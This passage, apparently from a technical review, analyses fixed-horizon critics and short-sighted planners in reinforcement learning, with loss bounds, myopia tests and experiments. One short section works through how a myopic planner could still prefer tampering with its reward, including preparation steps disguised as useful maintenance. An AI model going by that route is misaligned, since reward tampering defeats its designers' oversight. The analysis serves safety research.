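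The influence of later rewards usually weakens beyond H, the longest horizon in training. If the targets are sums of observed rewards, none of them includes a reward after step H, so later rewards can affect a prediction only if the network fails to distinguish between some states. Bootstrapped targets allow more leakage because the target for horizon h includes the network's own prediction for h − 1 at the next state, which may already be slightly affected by rewards up to H steps after that state. Over many updates, the influence can extend past H.

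Separate networks prevent this at a higher cost, and the one-way sharing in *Short-to-Long* is a cheaper alternative.

### Choosing settings by long-run results

Engineers usually try several horizons, network sizes and saved copies of the critic, called *checkpoints*, and keep whichever does best over full episodes rather than over L steps. In the lunar-landing task, for example, De Asis and colleagues reported the settings with the best average return over full episodes.

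Selecting critics by their full-episode returns can bring in the far future even when no critic learns from it. Suppose route A is worth 5.0 within the window and route B is worth 4.9, but B leads to a reward of 100 afterwards. An exact planner takes A. If an engineer trains ten critics with errors of around 0.2 in either direction, a few will rank B above A. Those will get the highest returns over full episodes, so the engineer will keep one of those critics. If the later reward were −100, the engineer would keep a critic that ranked A first.

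Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection can have this effect on learners designed to be myopic. The title refers to algorithms that change the data they will later receive. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
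|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time and average −0.5 per step, although it could average 0 by always cooperating. The researchers used a discount of 0, so an agent that cooperated often was not behaving myopically.

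Ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They added only this selection and kept the same rewards and discount. Learners in large populations often cooperated, and more frequent copying also made cooperation more common.

Part of the reason is that selection works over a longer period than the learners do. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. Yet population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. The researchers suggest that this selection also relied on a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated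 on the previous step too and is now receiving the benefit.

They found the same correlation without selection. A Q-learning agent with a discount of 0 ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps suggested that the habit persists. The agent could not observe its previous choice, so it kept a single average reward for each action. While it mostly cooperated, each cooperation usually followed another and earned about 0. When it switched to defecting, it gained 0.5 once and then lost 0.5 at every step until it switched back. The averages for the two actions therefore stayed almost equal, at about −0.07.

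This failure arose when the agent started in a state of cooperation with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without a special start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The failure is plainly an error rather than a preference, since no target contained the next step's reward. A critic that received the previous choice as part of the state would learn that defecting earns 0.5 more whichever choice came before. For a planner, the risk is a critic that lacks part of the relevant state.

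Krueger and colleagues tested a more realistic version of the selection effect in a simulation of news recommendation. In the simulation, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and changed how likely that type of user was to return. They trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection was associated with larger changes when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below. The simulation guaranteed that users would change in every version, so the result concerns how much change selection adds.

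How much this applies to a planner depends on how strong the selection is. Picking the best of 40 combinations of settings once is much weaker selection than copying winners hundreds of times, because a single choice can only exploit errors that one of the candidates already has. If route A were ahead by 3 instead of 0.1, none of the ten critics would rank B first, so the engineer could not select one that did. Repeated copying and further training can build on small errors until the planner acts as if it had a preference about the far future.

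As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and selection after every step. Rotation did not help in the news simulation. A planner's designers could more directly score each candidate by its reward over L steps from many starting states, but they would lose the information about which settings work best over a whole episode.

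### Steps that stand for long stretches of time

An eight-step window can cover a short or long time, depending on what counts as a step. The longer steps that De Asis suggested for saving computation can be whole routines, often called *options*, that each run for many basic steps. For example, "walk to the station" might be one step for the planner and 600 for the robot's motors.

If h counts routines, the critic adds up all the rewards received during them, so the planner has preferences about rewards far away in clock time. There is still a cut-off, but we can no longer tell from h = 8 when it comes.

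The planner can also move the cut-off by choosing slower routines. Suppose a quick routine takes one minute and earns a reward of 1, while a slow one takes 30 minutes and earns 15. Over a window of eight routines, the quick one is worth 8 and the slow one 120. The planner chooses the slow routine, which earns half as much per minute, because its window then covers four hours instead of eight minutes. With penalties in place of rewards, the planner would favour quick routines for the same reason.

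Counting basic steps removes the bias. A routine that lasts k basic steps should use up k steps of the horizon, so the target becomes the rewards during the routine plus $\gamma^k V^{h-k}$ at the state where it ends. This is the earlier n-step target, with n equal to the routine's length. If the routine would run past the horizon, the program counts only the rewards from its first h steps.

### How to test a planner

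The most direct test is to train the planner from scratch in each of two environments that are identical for the first L steps and differ afterwards, then compare its first actions. Retraining is essential because a critic that has finished training can't respond to a reward changed later, so it would pass the test regardless of how it had learned.

The later reward must be impossible to reach within L steps by any route, and it should be tested at several values, such as 100, 0 and −100. A preference moves the planner towards the gain and away from the loss, whereas an error might move it in either direction. Varying the distance to the reward helps to identify the cause. If the critic bootstraps from itself, the reward's effect fades by a factor of γ per step, whereas an effect that comes from shared layers should weaken around H.

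Random variation between training runs can make it hard to tell whether a planner is myopic. If the planner takes some action in half of its runs, detecting a rise to 60% requires nearly 400 runs in each environment by the usual statistical standards. Training both critics on the same recorded data, with only the later rewards changed, removes some of this variation. It also prevents the new rewards from changing which states the agent visits, a change that would alter the critic's errors everywhere.

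A less demanding test checks only the critic. It compares $V^h - V^{h-1}$ with the discounted reward at step h, averaged over many runs of a fixed policy from the same state. The test has to start at $V^1$, because an error that adds the same amount to the value at every horizon cancels in the later differences. It should include states where the search stops, since those may be rare in the training data.

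The tests detect different faults:

| Source of influence | Change later rewards and retrain the critic | Also repeat the choice of settings | Compare $V^h - V^{h-1}$ with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic bootstraps from itself | Choice shifts towards later gains | Same | Differences close to zero |
| Layers shared across horizons | Choice may shift either way | Same | Errors at some horizons |
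| Selection by full-episode return | No consistent shift | Choice shifts towards later gains | Possibly small errors |
| Steps that stand for long routines | No shift if L counts routines | Same | Match, per routine |
| Critic evaluates a policy trained for the long run | Shift only if that policy is retrained too | Same | Match |

The last row covers the earlier case in which a distant prize changed the policy that the critic was predicting. This critic can be perfectly accurate, so checking its predictions will never reveal the prize's influence.

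None of the work on fixed-horizon critics described so far includes the two-environment test. Ruggeri and colleagues made a similar comparison of neighbouring horizons in their taxi study. Krueger and colleagues ran the closest published test of whether a supposedly myopic learner behaves myopically, but their agents did no search and had no horizon longer than one step.

### Short-sighted planners can still do damage

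A planner could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous, because a harmful action may bring reward within the window. In the game that Krueger and colleagues used, the properly myopic agent takes a gain of 0.5 now, which reduces its own reward by 1 a step later.

Tampering with the reward can be just as quick. Suppose honest work earns 1 per step, while tampering takes three steps without reward and then yields 5 per step. Over a ten-step window, working earns 10 and tampering earns 35. Even over a four-step window, tampering earns 5 and working earns 4. The planner prefers to work only if the window is three steps or fewer, and its designers would need to know how long tampering takes to choose such a window.

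That protection also assumes that the preparation earns no reward. If the first three steps looked like useful maintenance and earned 1.1 each, a three-step planner would start them for that reward. After the first step, the first reward of 5 would be within its horizon.

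## How much return can a short horizon lose, in theory?

In a discounted task, the maximum return a planner can lose by leaving out the tail value shrinks by a factor of γ with each step added to its window. Without discounting, the loss can grow for as long as the task lasts. These are worst cases, and in some tasks a short window loses no return or even improves the result.

### The error in a prediction

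A fixed-horizon value leaves out the rewards after step h. If no reward is larger than $R_{max}$ in size, those rewards add up to at most $\gamma^h R_{max} + \gamma^{h+1} R_{max} + \dots$, so for any policy

$$|v^h(s) - v(s)| \le \frac{\gamma^h R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where v is the ordinary discounted value. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, long-run values can reach 100. The error is then at most about 37 at h = 100 and 0.7 at h = 500. The table gives the largest possible error as a share of $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$.

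| Discount γ | h = 10 | h = 100 | h = 500 | Steps needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | under 0.001% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 4,603 |

De Asis and colleagues state this bound for prediction and study the effect on control only in experiments. The same bound holds for control when the planner has an exact model and an exact critic, even though the planner acts on the value again at every step, and a small error in the value could in principle make control much worse.

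### The loss from acting on it

We consider a receding-horizon planner with window L in a continuing task, and write R for the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the value of every L-step plan by the same amount, so it doesn't change the planner's choices or its loss. We can therefore assume that all rewards lie between 0 and R.

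The best L-step value $v_*^L$ is then at least as large as $v_*^{L-1}$ in every state, since an extra step can't reduce the total. Let π be the planner's behaviour, and write $T_\pi v$ for the value of taking one step of π and then receiving v. The planner picks the action that maximises the next reward plus the discounted value of $v_*^{L-1}$, so

$$T_\pi v_*^{L-1} = v_*^L$$

Replacing $v_*^{L-1}$ on the left with the larger $v_*^L$ gives

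$$T_\pi v_*^L \ge v_*^L$$

One step of the planner followed by the best L-step return is therefore worth at least as much as the best L-step return now. Applying $T_\pi$ repeatedly extends this to any number of planner steps. As the number of steps grows, the discount shrinks the final term towards zero, which leaves the planner's long-run value, so $v_\pi \ge v_*^L$.

The best possible policy collects at most $v_*^L$ in its first L steps and at most $\gamma^L R/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. Hence

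$$v_*(s) - v_\pi(s) \le \frac{\gamma^L R}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a 100-step window can lose up to 37 units of return, and a 500-step window up to 0.7. If episodes can end, every later step counts as a reward of 0, so the reward range used to calculate R must include zero.

No tighter bound holds without more assumptions about the task. Suppose one route gives no reward for L steps and then a reward of 1 per step forever, while another gives 0.001 immediately and then nothing. A planner that looks only L steps ahead chooses the second route and loses almost exactly $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$.

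The proof also requires the planner to use the task's own discount inside its window. In Lattimore and Hutter's example of a reward that grows while the agent waits, a planner that doesn't discount inside its window never collects, however long the window is. If the task has a discount of 0.9, the best policy is worth about 0.61 and this planner gets nothing, so it loses more than the bound of 0.42 for a 30-step window. With a discount of 0.9 inside the window, even a two-step planner collects at the right time.

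Control theorists have studied such bounds for decades under the name *rolling-horizon control*. *Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes* (Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre, 1990) gives conditions under which the planner's reward approaches the optimum geometrically as the horizon grows. *Stochastic control up to a hitting time* (2008) covers tasks that end when the system reaches a target, and notes that its bounds for the planner and for a finite-horizon prediction are identical, as in the derivation above.

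### Adding errors in the critic

A learned critic also makes mistakes within its horizon. Suppose its predictions are within e of the correct h-step values at every leaf, and the planner searches d steps with an exact model. The search discounts each leaf error by $\gamma^d$, and an error can make one action look too good and another too bad, so a single decision can be wrong by up to $2\gamma^d e$. Carrying this through the same proof gives

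$$v_*(s) - v_\pi(s) \le \frac{\gamma^L R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma^d e}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term depends only on the length of the whole window, while the second falls only when the search gets deeper. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, L = 500 and e = 0.1, the first term is 0.7. The second is 18 for a ten-step search and 7 for a 100-step search. A longer critic horizon reduces the first term but may increase the second, because errors can grow as they pass from one horizon to the next.

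For a long-run critic whose values are within ε of the optimal ones, the corresponding bound is $2\gamma^d \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A fixed-horizon critic therefore has the better guarantee only if its error over h steps is smaller than the long-run critic's error over the whole future by enough to offset the rewards it omits after that.

*On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, 2022) describes the loss as of order $\gamma^d$ times the largest leaf error and calls the choice of leaf values a critical issue. This omits a constant that matters when γ is close to 1. Treating the missing tail as an ordinary leaf error, with $\varepsilon = \gamma^h R/(1-\gamma)$, would give a bound of 131 for a 500-step window, which is useless on a scale of 100. The direct proof gives 0.7 because it uses the fact that a longer horizon can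 only raise the values.

Errors in the chain of horizons also affect how often the agent should make a new plan. Learning each horizon from the one below is a form of *value iteration*, which repeatedly applies the operator T from the search calculation. If each round adds an error of up to ε, the usual bound on lost return for an agent that always acts on the final values is $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the long run, or 9,900ε at γ = 0.99. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that cycling through the policies from the last m rounds multiplies this bound by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^m)$. A fixed-horizon agent would do this by acting on $Q^H$, then $Q^{H-1}$ and so on for m steps before returning to $Q^H$. Ten steps reduce the bound to about a tenth, and very long cycles reduce it to 99ε. An agent that follows its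 plan for a while therefore has a better guarantee, but it won't necessarily do better in a particular task.

### Without discounting

As γ approaches 1, the bounds above grow without limit, and so can the loss itself. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent can, at any step, make a single investment that costs 2 immediately and pays 0.3 on every later step. A planner with L = 7 counts the cost and six payments, for a total of −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, so it refuses. The same calculation applies at every later step, so it never invests. A planner with L = 8 counts one more payment, gets a total of 0.1 and invests immediately.

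The seven-step planner's return is 27.7 behind after 100 steps and 297.7 behind after 1,000, but adding one step to its window prevents the whole loss.

With a discount of 0.99, the seven-step planner still refuses and the eight-step planner still accepts, but the total loss is now limited to 27.7. The general bound for L = 7 is about 214, since rewards range from −2 to 0.3. The loss is far below this worst case even though the example was designed to make a short window perform badly.

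In some undiscounted tasks, the environment limits how long a decision can matter. Suppose that at every step the environment has a 10% chance of resetting to a random starting state, whatever the agent does. A decision made now affects rewards L steps ahead only if no reset happens first, and the probability of that is about $0.9^L$. By a standard argument, a planner with an L-step window then loses at most $0.9^{L-1}R$ per step on average. For a 50-step window and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.006. The total loss can still grow slowly over an endless task.

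*Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* proves a general version for tasks whose rules can change over time. It measures how much control the agent has over the distant future and shows that this measure acts much like a discount factor. For any fixed window, the error goes to zero as that control decreases. The investment example does not meet the condition because nothing ever wipes out the investment.

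Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre's conditions for geometric convergence also cover average reward, and *Approximate Receding Horizon Approach for Markov Decision Processes* extends the analysis to planners that only approximately solve the problem inside the window. *Average cost optimal control under weak ergodicity hypotheses* (2019) makes a weaker assumption, that the cost of a step grows at least in proportion to the long-run cost of being in that state. It proves only that every window beyond some length keeps the system stable, and it does not give that length.

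### When a short horizon costs nothing

A planner can choose the best action in every state even if all its value estimates are wrong. Suppose the best action in each state beats every worse one by more than Δ in long-run value, and rewards lie between 0 and R. Ignoring rewards beyond an L-step window lowers an action's value by at most $\gamma^L R/(1-\gamma)$. If this bound is no more than Δ, the planner still picks the best action and loses no return. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and Δ = 5, a window of 299 steps is enough to guarantee this. Much shorter windows are enough if the ignored rewards are similar whichever action the agent takes, because subtracting the same amount from every action's value doesn't change their ranking.

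A longer horizon can lead to a worse choice than a shorter one. Suppose route A pays 1 immediately and then nothing, while route B pays 0, 0, 0, 2 and then −10. A three-step planner correctly takes A, a four-step planner takes B, and a five-step planner takes A again. For this reason, *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) calls a horizon sufficient only if it and every longer horizon keep the loss within the chosen limit.

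*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives evidence on how often tasks need little look-ahead. The study covers 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on small grid worlds. The researchers enumerated every state to compute values exactly. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some to keep the number of states manageable.

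An agent could act optimally in 104 of the 155 environments (67%) by trying each possible action, assuming random behaviour afterwards, and choosing the action with the highest average return. The same method worked in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO, a popular learning algorithm, solved within five million steps. In nearly all the environments, searching a few steps ahead before assuming random behaviour was enough to act optimally.

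Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* as $k + \log_A m$, where k is the number of steps searched exhaustively, A is the number of actions and m is the number of random simulations needed from each leaf. They choose the k that minimizes the sum. The logarithm converts simulations into equivalent search steps. For example, with four actions, a one-step search with 64 simulations per leaf uses 256 simulations, which is also the number of four-step action sequences, so the effective horizon is 1 + 3 = 4.

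The random simulations run to the end of the episode rather than stopping after four steps, so the leaf values include every later reward. A fixed-horizon critic for random behaviour would give the same results if its horizon covered the rest of the episode, but the 67% figure does not show that a critic with a shorter horizon would.

The researchers also computed W, the smallest window for which a planner that ignores all later rewards is optimal. The effective horizon was smaller than W in 82% of the environments. One of their examples shows why. If every correct action immediately earns 1, a one-step window is enough. If the same rewards all arrive at the end of the episode, W becomes the length of the whole episode, but the effective horizon doesn't change, because random behaviour still earns more on average after a correct first action. Short search is therefore often enough in these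 environments when the leaf values cover the rest of the episode, and less often when they don't.

The structure of the task can also make the future irrelevant to a decision. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for such structure when the planner's model is accurate. One of their measures is the largest difference κ between the best long-run values of any two states. Their bound concerns discounts, but κ is useful for a hard cut-off too. Adding a constant to all the leaf values changes no decision, so leaving out the tail amounts to a leaf error of at most κ/2, and the earlier formula gives a loss of at most

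$$\frac{\gamma^L \kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound is tighter than the first when κ is smaller than R, meaning that being in the worst state instead of the best loses less return over the whole future than one bad reward does. Another measure is how much the agent's actions can change the probabilities of the next state. If actions can't change these probabilities, they all lead to the same distribution of future states, so a one-step window is optimal.

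### Short horizons and unreliable models

So far the model has been exact. If a program estimates its model from limited data, a longer horizon gives it more opportunities to rely on the model's mistakes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives nothing at first and has a 1% chance of leading to a reward of 50 three steps later. The risky action's true expected value is 0.5. If the program has tried it five times and reached the reward once, it estimates the chance at 20% and the action's value at 10. A planner that looks far enough ahead to include that reward chooses the risky action, but one with a two-step horizon chooses the safe one.

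Such a lucky sample occurs about 5% of the time with one risky action, but with 20 risky actions, each tried five times, the chance that at least one looks this good is 63%. A long-range planner will choose whichever action was luckiest in the data, which is the same problem as overfitting in machine learning.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) developed this argument for discounts in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguished the discount that defines success, $\gamma_{eval}$, from a smaller discount γ that the planner uses. They first counted the policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, given a known reward function. With γ = 0 there is only one, apart from ties, because the planner takes the largest immediate reward in every state. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and it includes almost every policy when γ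 is close enough to 1.

They then proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here n is the number of times the program has sampled each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of possible policies at the planner's discount. The first term bounds the return lost by looking less far ahead, and the second bounds the return lost because the model is inaccurate. Raising γ reduces the first term and increases the second, so an intermediate value usually gives the best guarantee, and more data favours a larger value. The bound is very loose. Planning with a discount of 0.9 when the true one is 0.99 makes the first term 90, when the largest possible return is 100.

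Experiments showed the same pattern more convincingly. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and estimated models of them using 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour. The true discount was 0.99, but the best discount for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. A discount of 0.65 has a nominal horizon of about three steps by the usual rule.

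With a hard cut-off, a one-step window still allows only one policy, and a long enough window still allows almost every policy. But their proof that the set of allowed policies never shrinks as the window grows no longer works. The proof gives each state a chance of staying put, which makes a planner with a large discount factor behave like one with a smaller discount factor. In a hard window, the same change would make the number of real moves random instead of giving a shorter fixed window.

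The trade-off itself survives. If the estimated model makes the L-step action values wrong by up to E, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^L R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2E}{1-\gamma}$$

If the rewards are known and the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most p for each action, then E is at most pRL(L − 1)/4. A longer window reduces the first term, but this bound on E grows with roughly the square of L.

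Jiang and colleagues also tested a hard cut-off directly. They ran UCT, a tree-search program that samples simulated sequences of actions, on RockSample, a benchmark with episodes of hundreds of steps, and varied the maximum sequence length up to 20 steps. An intermediate length always gave the highest return, and the best length increased as they raised the number of samples from 5,000 to 20,000 and 100,000. The simulator was accurate, so the errors came from having too few samples to judge long sequences, and a deeper search with more samples could still do better.

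To choose a discount in practice, they split the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the result with a model built from the third. This did almost as well as the best fixed discount at every amount of data. But the scoring used the full discount of 0.99, so a designer who chose a window this way would let long-run reward influence the planner through its settings.

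### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that short horizons may be especially useful when an agent has incomplete information. They generated 10,000 random tasks, each with ten states, and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. For each version, they estimated the *Blackwell discount factor*, the level above which raising the discount factor no longer changes the best policy. It tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. With a single observation it was zero, since every action leads to the same observation.

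The two extremes also apply to a hard cut-off, but there may be no window length beyond which the planner's choice stops changing. Suppose route A pays 0.6 at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0, while route B pays 1 at every step. A is better for any discount above 2/3. An undiscounted planner chooses B if its window has an odd number of steps and A if it has an even number, however long the window is. Discounting inside the window fixes this, because later steps eventually count for too little to reverse the choice.

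Lefebvre and Durand also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agents earned a reward of 1 per step until the pole fell or the episode reached 500 steps. With accurate sensors, the largest discount factor, 0.98, worked best. With moderate noise, smaller discount factors could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

A hard window of similar length would probably not have this benefit. A discount of 0.73, with a nominal horizon of about four steps, still gives slight weight to a fall 20 steps away. A planner with a hard four-step window would gain nothing from correcting a slow tilt until a fall was within four steps, and by then it might be too late to prevent the fall.

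## What have experiments found about short horizons?

Short horizons have sometimes sped up early learning in agents that act on fixed-horizon values, but there is little evidence that they lead to better final behaviour. More recent work gets good results on larger tasks by using short horizons to help an agent that still optimizes for long-run reward. No published experiment appears to have tested a planner with a fixed-horizon critic.

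### The slippery maze

De Asis and colleagues designed a maze to test whether predicting too far ahead can slow learning. The agent starts in the centre of a small grid and has to reach the bottom-right corner, with a reward of −1 for every step. Three times in four, a random move replaces the one the agent chose. The random move sometimes matches the chosen one, so the agent goes where it intended about 44% of the time. The shortest path is 14 steps, but the random moves mean that even an optimal policy takes 61.77 steps on average.

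The researchers ran undiscounted FHQ-learning with horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning at discounts of 0.875, 0.938, 0.969 and 0.979, which have the same nominal horizons. All the agents took a random action one time in ten. For each combination of horizon and step size, they averaged the length of the first 100 episodes over 100 runs.

The eight-step agent did poorly, but the 16-step agent did much better than the agents with longer horizons. The four discounts gave similar results, which De Asis and colleagues suggest is because every discounted value still includes some of the noisy distant future.

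An eight-step critic can't guide the agent at the start. In any state eight or more moves from the goal, the next eight rewards are all −1, so every action has a value of −8. The agent has to wander to within seven moves of the goal before one action has a higher value than another.

De Asis and colleagues attribute the weaker results at 32 and 48 steps to noise. The number of steps to the goal varies widely between attempts, and with a constant step size the estimates keep shifting towards the latest outcome. A 16-step value leaves out much of this variation.

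Another mechanism could produce the same ranking. The chance of 14 successful moves in a row is about 1 in 106,000, so even an exact 16-step critic would barely distinguish between actions at the start. But if all the estimates begin at zero, each attempt at an action lowers its estimate, so the agent explores by favouring whatever it has tried least. This effect lasts longer at long horizons because the estimates have further to fall, to nearly −48 instead of −16. We can't tell from the experiment whether noise or prolonged exploration held back the longer horizons.

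The averages also include the long episodes at the start of each run, so they measure how quickly an agent learns within 100 episodes rather than how good its policy could become. With exact values and a long enough horizon, FHQ-learning would find the 61.77-step policy.

### More time in the maze

Ferguson's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Exploring One-Step Fixed Horizon Q Learning in Tabular Stochastic Environments*, used the same maze but ran it for 1,000 episodes instead of 100. The table shows the average length of the last 100 episodes, again over 100 runs, for two initial values of the step size, which shrank during training.

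| Horizon | Steps per episode, initial step size 0.1 | Initial step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.3 | 188.5 |
| 16 | 72.4 | 97.6 |
| 32 | 72.3 | 94.7 |
| 48 | 73.3 | 94.7 |

With the smaller step size, the eight-step agent did significantly worse than the others, but the 16-, 32- and 48-step agents did not differ significantly. The 16-step agent no longer had its early advantage, but it still made only a third as many updates per time step as the 48-step agent.

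The eight-step agent did surprisingly well, given that its exact values tie over much of the maze. Unfinished learning may explain this, because estimates that haven't yet reached −8 can still differ. That explanation would also fit two of Ferguson's other observations. The agent got worse over time with the larger step size, which brings the estimates to −8 sooner. When the smaller step size stayed constant at 0.1, the agent's final episodes averaged 98 steps instead of 77.

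A student thesis deserves less weight than the original paper. Ferguson could not reproduce the original result for the eight-step horizon over the first 100 episodes, and notes that the paper omits some settings. In a version of the maze without slipping, agents at every horizon took about 30 steps when 14 were enough. Exploring one time in ten should add only two or three steps, so something else was limiting them. The thesis is still a useful check on the original claim because it shows how much the ranking can depend on when the measurement stops.

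### Letting the horizons vote

The agents in the maze chose actions using only their longest horizon. De Asis also tried a voting rule, under which the agent takes the action that is best at the most horizons. With this rule, short horizons might guide the agent early on, and longer ones might guide it later as their value estimates improve.

The test used HorizonChain, a chain of five states. In each state, the agent can exit immediately or move along the chain with a penalty of 1. The reward for exiting rises along the chain, and moving past the last state ends the episode with a large reward. A critic with a short horizon tends to assign a higher value to leaving early, because it counts the penalty for moving but not the large reward at the end.

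With H = 10, the vote can still favour the correct action, moving on, because the prize arrives on the fifth step and the values for horizons 5 to 10 include it. Once the values are accurate, moving on wins by at least six votes to four. With H = 7, only three horizons would include the prize, and the other four could outvote them. The agent would then exit early even though the longest horizon correctly favoured moving on. De Asis suggests making H about twice as long as the task requires.

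Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the voting agent earned substantially more than one that acted on $Q^{10}$. Both agents explored one time in ten. De Asis also recorded the longest horizon that agreed with the majority at the start of each episode. It rose from about 9.5 towards 10, which he reads as a sign that longer horizons gradually took over.

This measure is weak evidence of what happened early in training. If all ten horizons' votes were decided by coin toss, the longest horizon in the majority would average about 9.45. De Asis acknowledges that chance agreement raises the figure. The higher returns are better evidence for voting, but they come from one tiny task and could be due to averaging many estimates rather than gradually lengthening the horizon.

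### LunarLander

De Asis and colleagues trained the network described earlier, with shared layers and 64 horizons, in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. They compared it with DQN, the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. Neither method used a target network in the main comparison.

Each method trained for 500,000 frames, or about 1,000 episodes, in each of 30 runs. The fixed-horizon agent improved fairly steadily, and its results varied much less between runs than DQN's. DQN diverged immediately without discounting, and removing discounting affected the fixed-horizon agent much less. DQN also did considerably worse with wider hidden layers. A target network helped DQN slightly, but it still performed much worse than the fixed-horizon agent.

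An average episode lasted about 500 frames, so 64 steps covered roughly an eighth of it. That was probably enough because LunarLander rewards the agent throughout the descent for approaching the pad and slowing down. If the only reward came at touchdown, a 64-step critic would have the same problem as the eight-step critic in the maze.

The cut-off also changed the objective substantially. Both methods did best with a discount of 0.99, which places about 53% of the total weight beyond step 64. The fixed-horizon agent ignored rewards beyond that step but still earned more over whole episodes than the DQN agent. However, the DQN agent learned poorly, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the long-run objective is worse.

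De Asis and colleagues point out that predicting 64 related quantities could train the shared layers to represent the state better than predicting one. The agent's success may be due mostly to this effect, not to foresight. Researchers often add extra prediction tasks to a network to improve its representations. FHQ-learning needs its shorter horizons anyway, but predicting them could have the same benefit.

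Overestimation is another possible explanation. Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates in its targets, which tends to make its values too high. The researchers froze one trained network of each kind and compared its predictions with the actual returns in one randomly chosen episode per network. DQN's predictions showed signs of this bias, while the fixed-horizon predictions matched the actual 64-step returns relatively well. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary.

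One way to separate these explanations is to give DQN 64 extra fixed-horizon outputs but still have it choose actions using its ordinary long-run value. If it did as well as the fixed-horizon agent, better representation would explain most of the gain. Nobody appears to have run this comparison in LunarLander, but researchers have run a similar one on Atari games.

### Short horizons as a source of features

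*Short-to-Long*, the chain of four networks described earlier, separates the two roles completely. Only the last network, with a discount of 0.99, chooses actions. The shorter-range networks can help it learn by passing on their features, without changing the agent's objective.

*Short-to-Long* reports results on 57 Atari games, with four runs per game. The system did better than an ordinary agent in 40 games, and the median improvement was 0.049 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Ten games got worse by more than 0.01. The average scores at the end of training help to show where the gain came from:

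| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, discount 0.99 | 0.932 |
| Ordinary agent, enlarged to match Short-to-Long | 0.939 |
| Short-to-Long without passing features | 0.964 |
| Short-to-Long with all four discounts at 0.99 | 1.005 |
| One shared network predicting at four discounts, enlarged to match | 1.029 |
| Short-to-Long | 1.065 |

Making the ordinary agent about four times larger hardly helped, but a shared network of the same size that also predicted values at shorter discounts scored about 0.09 higher. This supports the idea that short-range predictions improve a network's features, and makes that explanation for the LunarLander result more plausible. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tasks differ and the Atari networks used four discounts instead of 64 hard cut-offs.

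Short-range targets may help because they are steadier. If an estimate 32 steps away changes, its effect on the current target is scaled by $\gamma^{32}$, which is about 21 times smaller at a discount of 0.9 than at 0.99. When the researchers tracked the targets during training, the targets drifted less in the shorter-range networks than when all the discounts were 0.99. A fixed-horizon target would reduce the effect of distant changes further, since changes beyond the horizon don't directly affect it.

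The same method also did better in 465 of 720 paired comparisons on simulated walking and running tasks, with an average gain of 39 points of return. On average, it was slightly behind during the first half of training. The researchers suggest that the short-range networks need time to develop useful features. On nine recorded datasets, where the agent could not gather new experience, the method did better in 28 of 45 pairs, with an average gain of 3.4 points on a normalised score.

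### Choosing a horizon to suit the task

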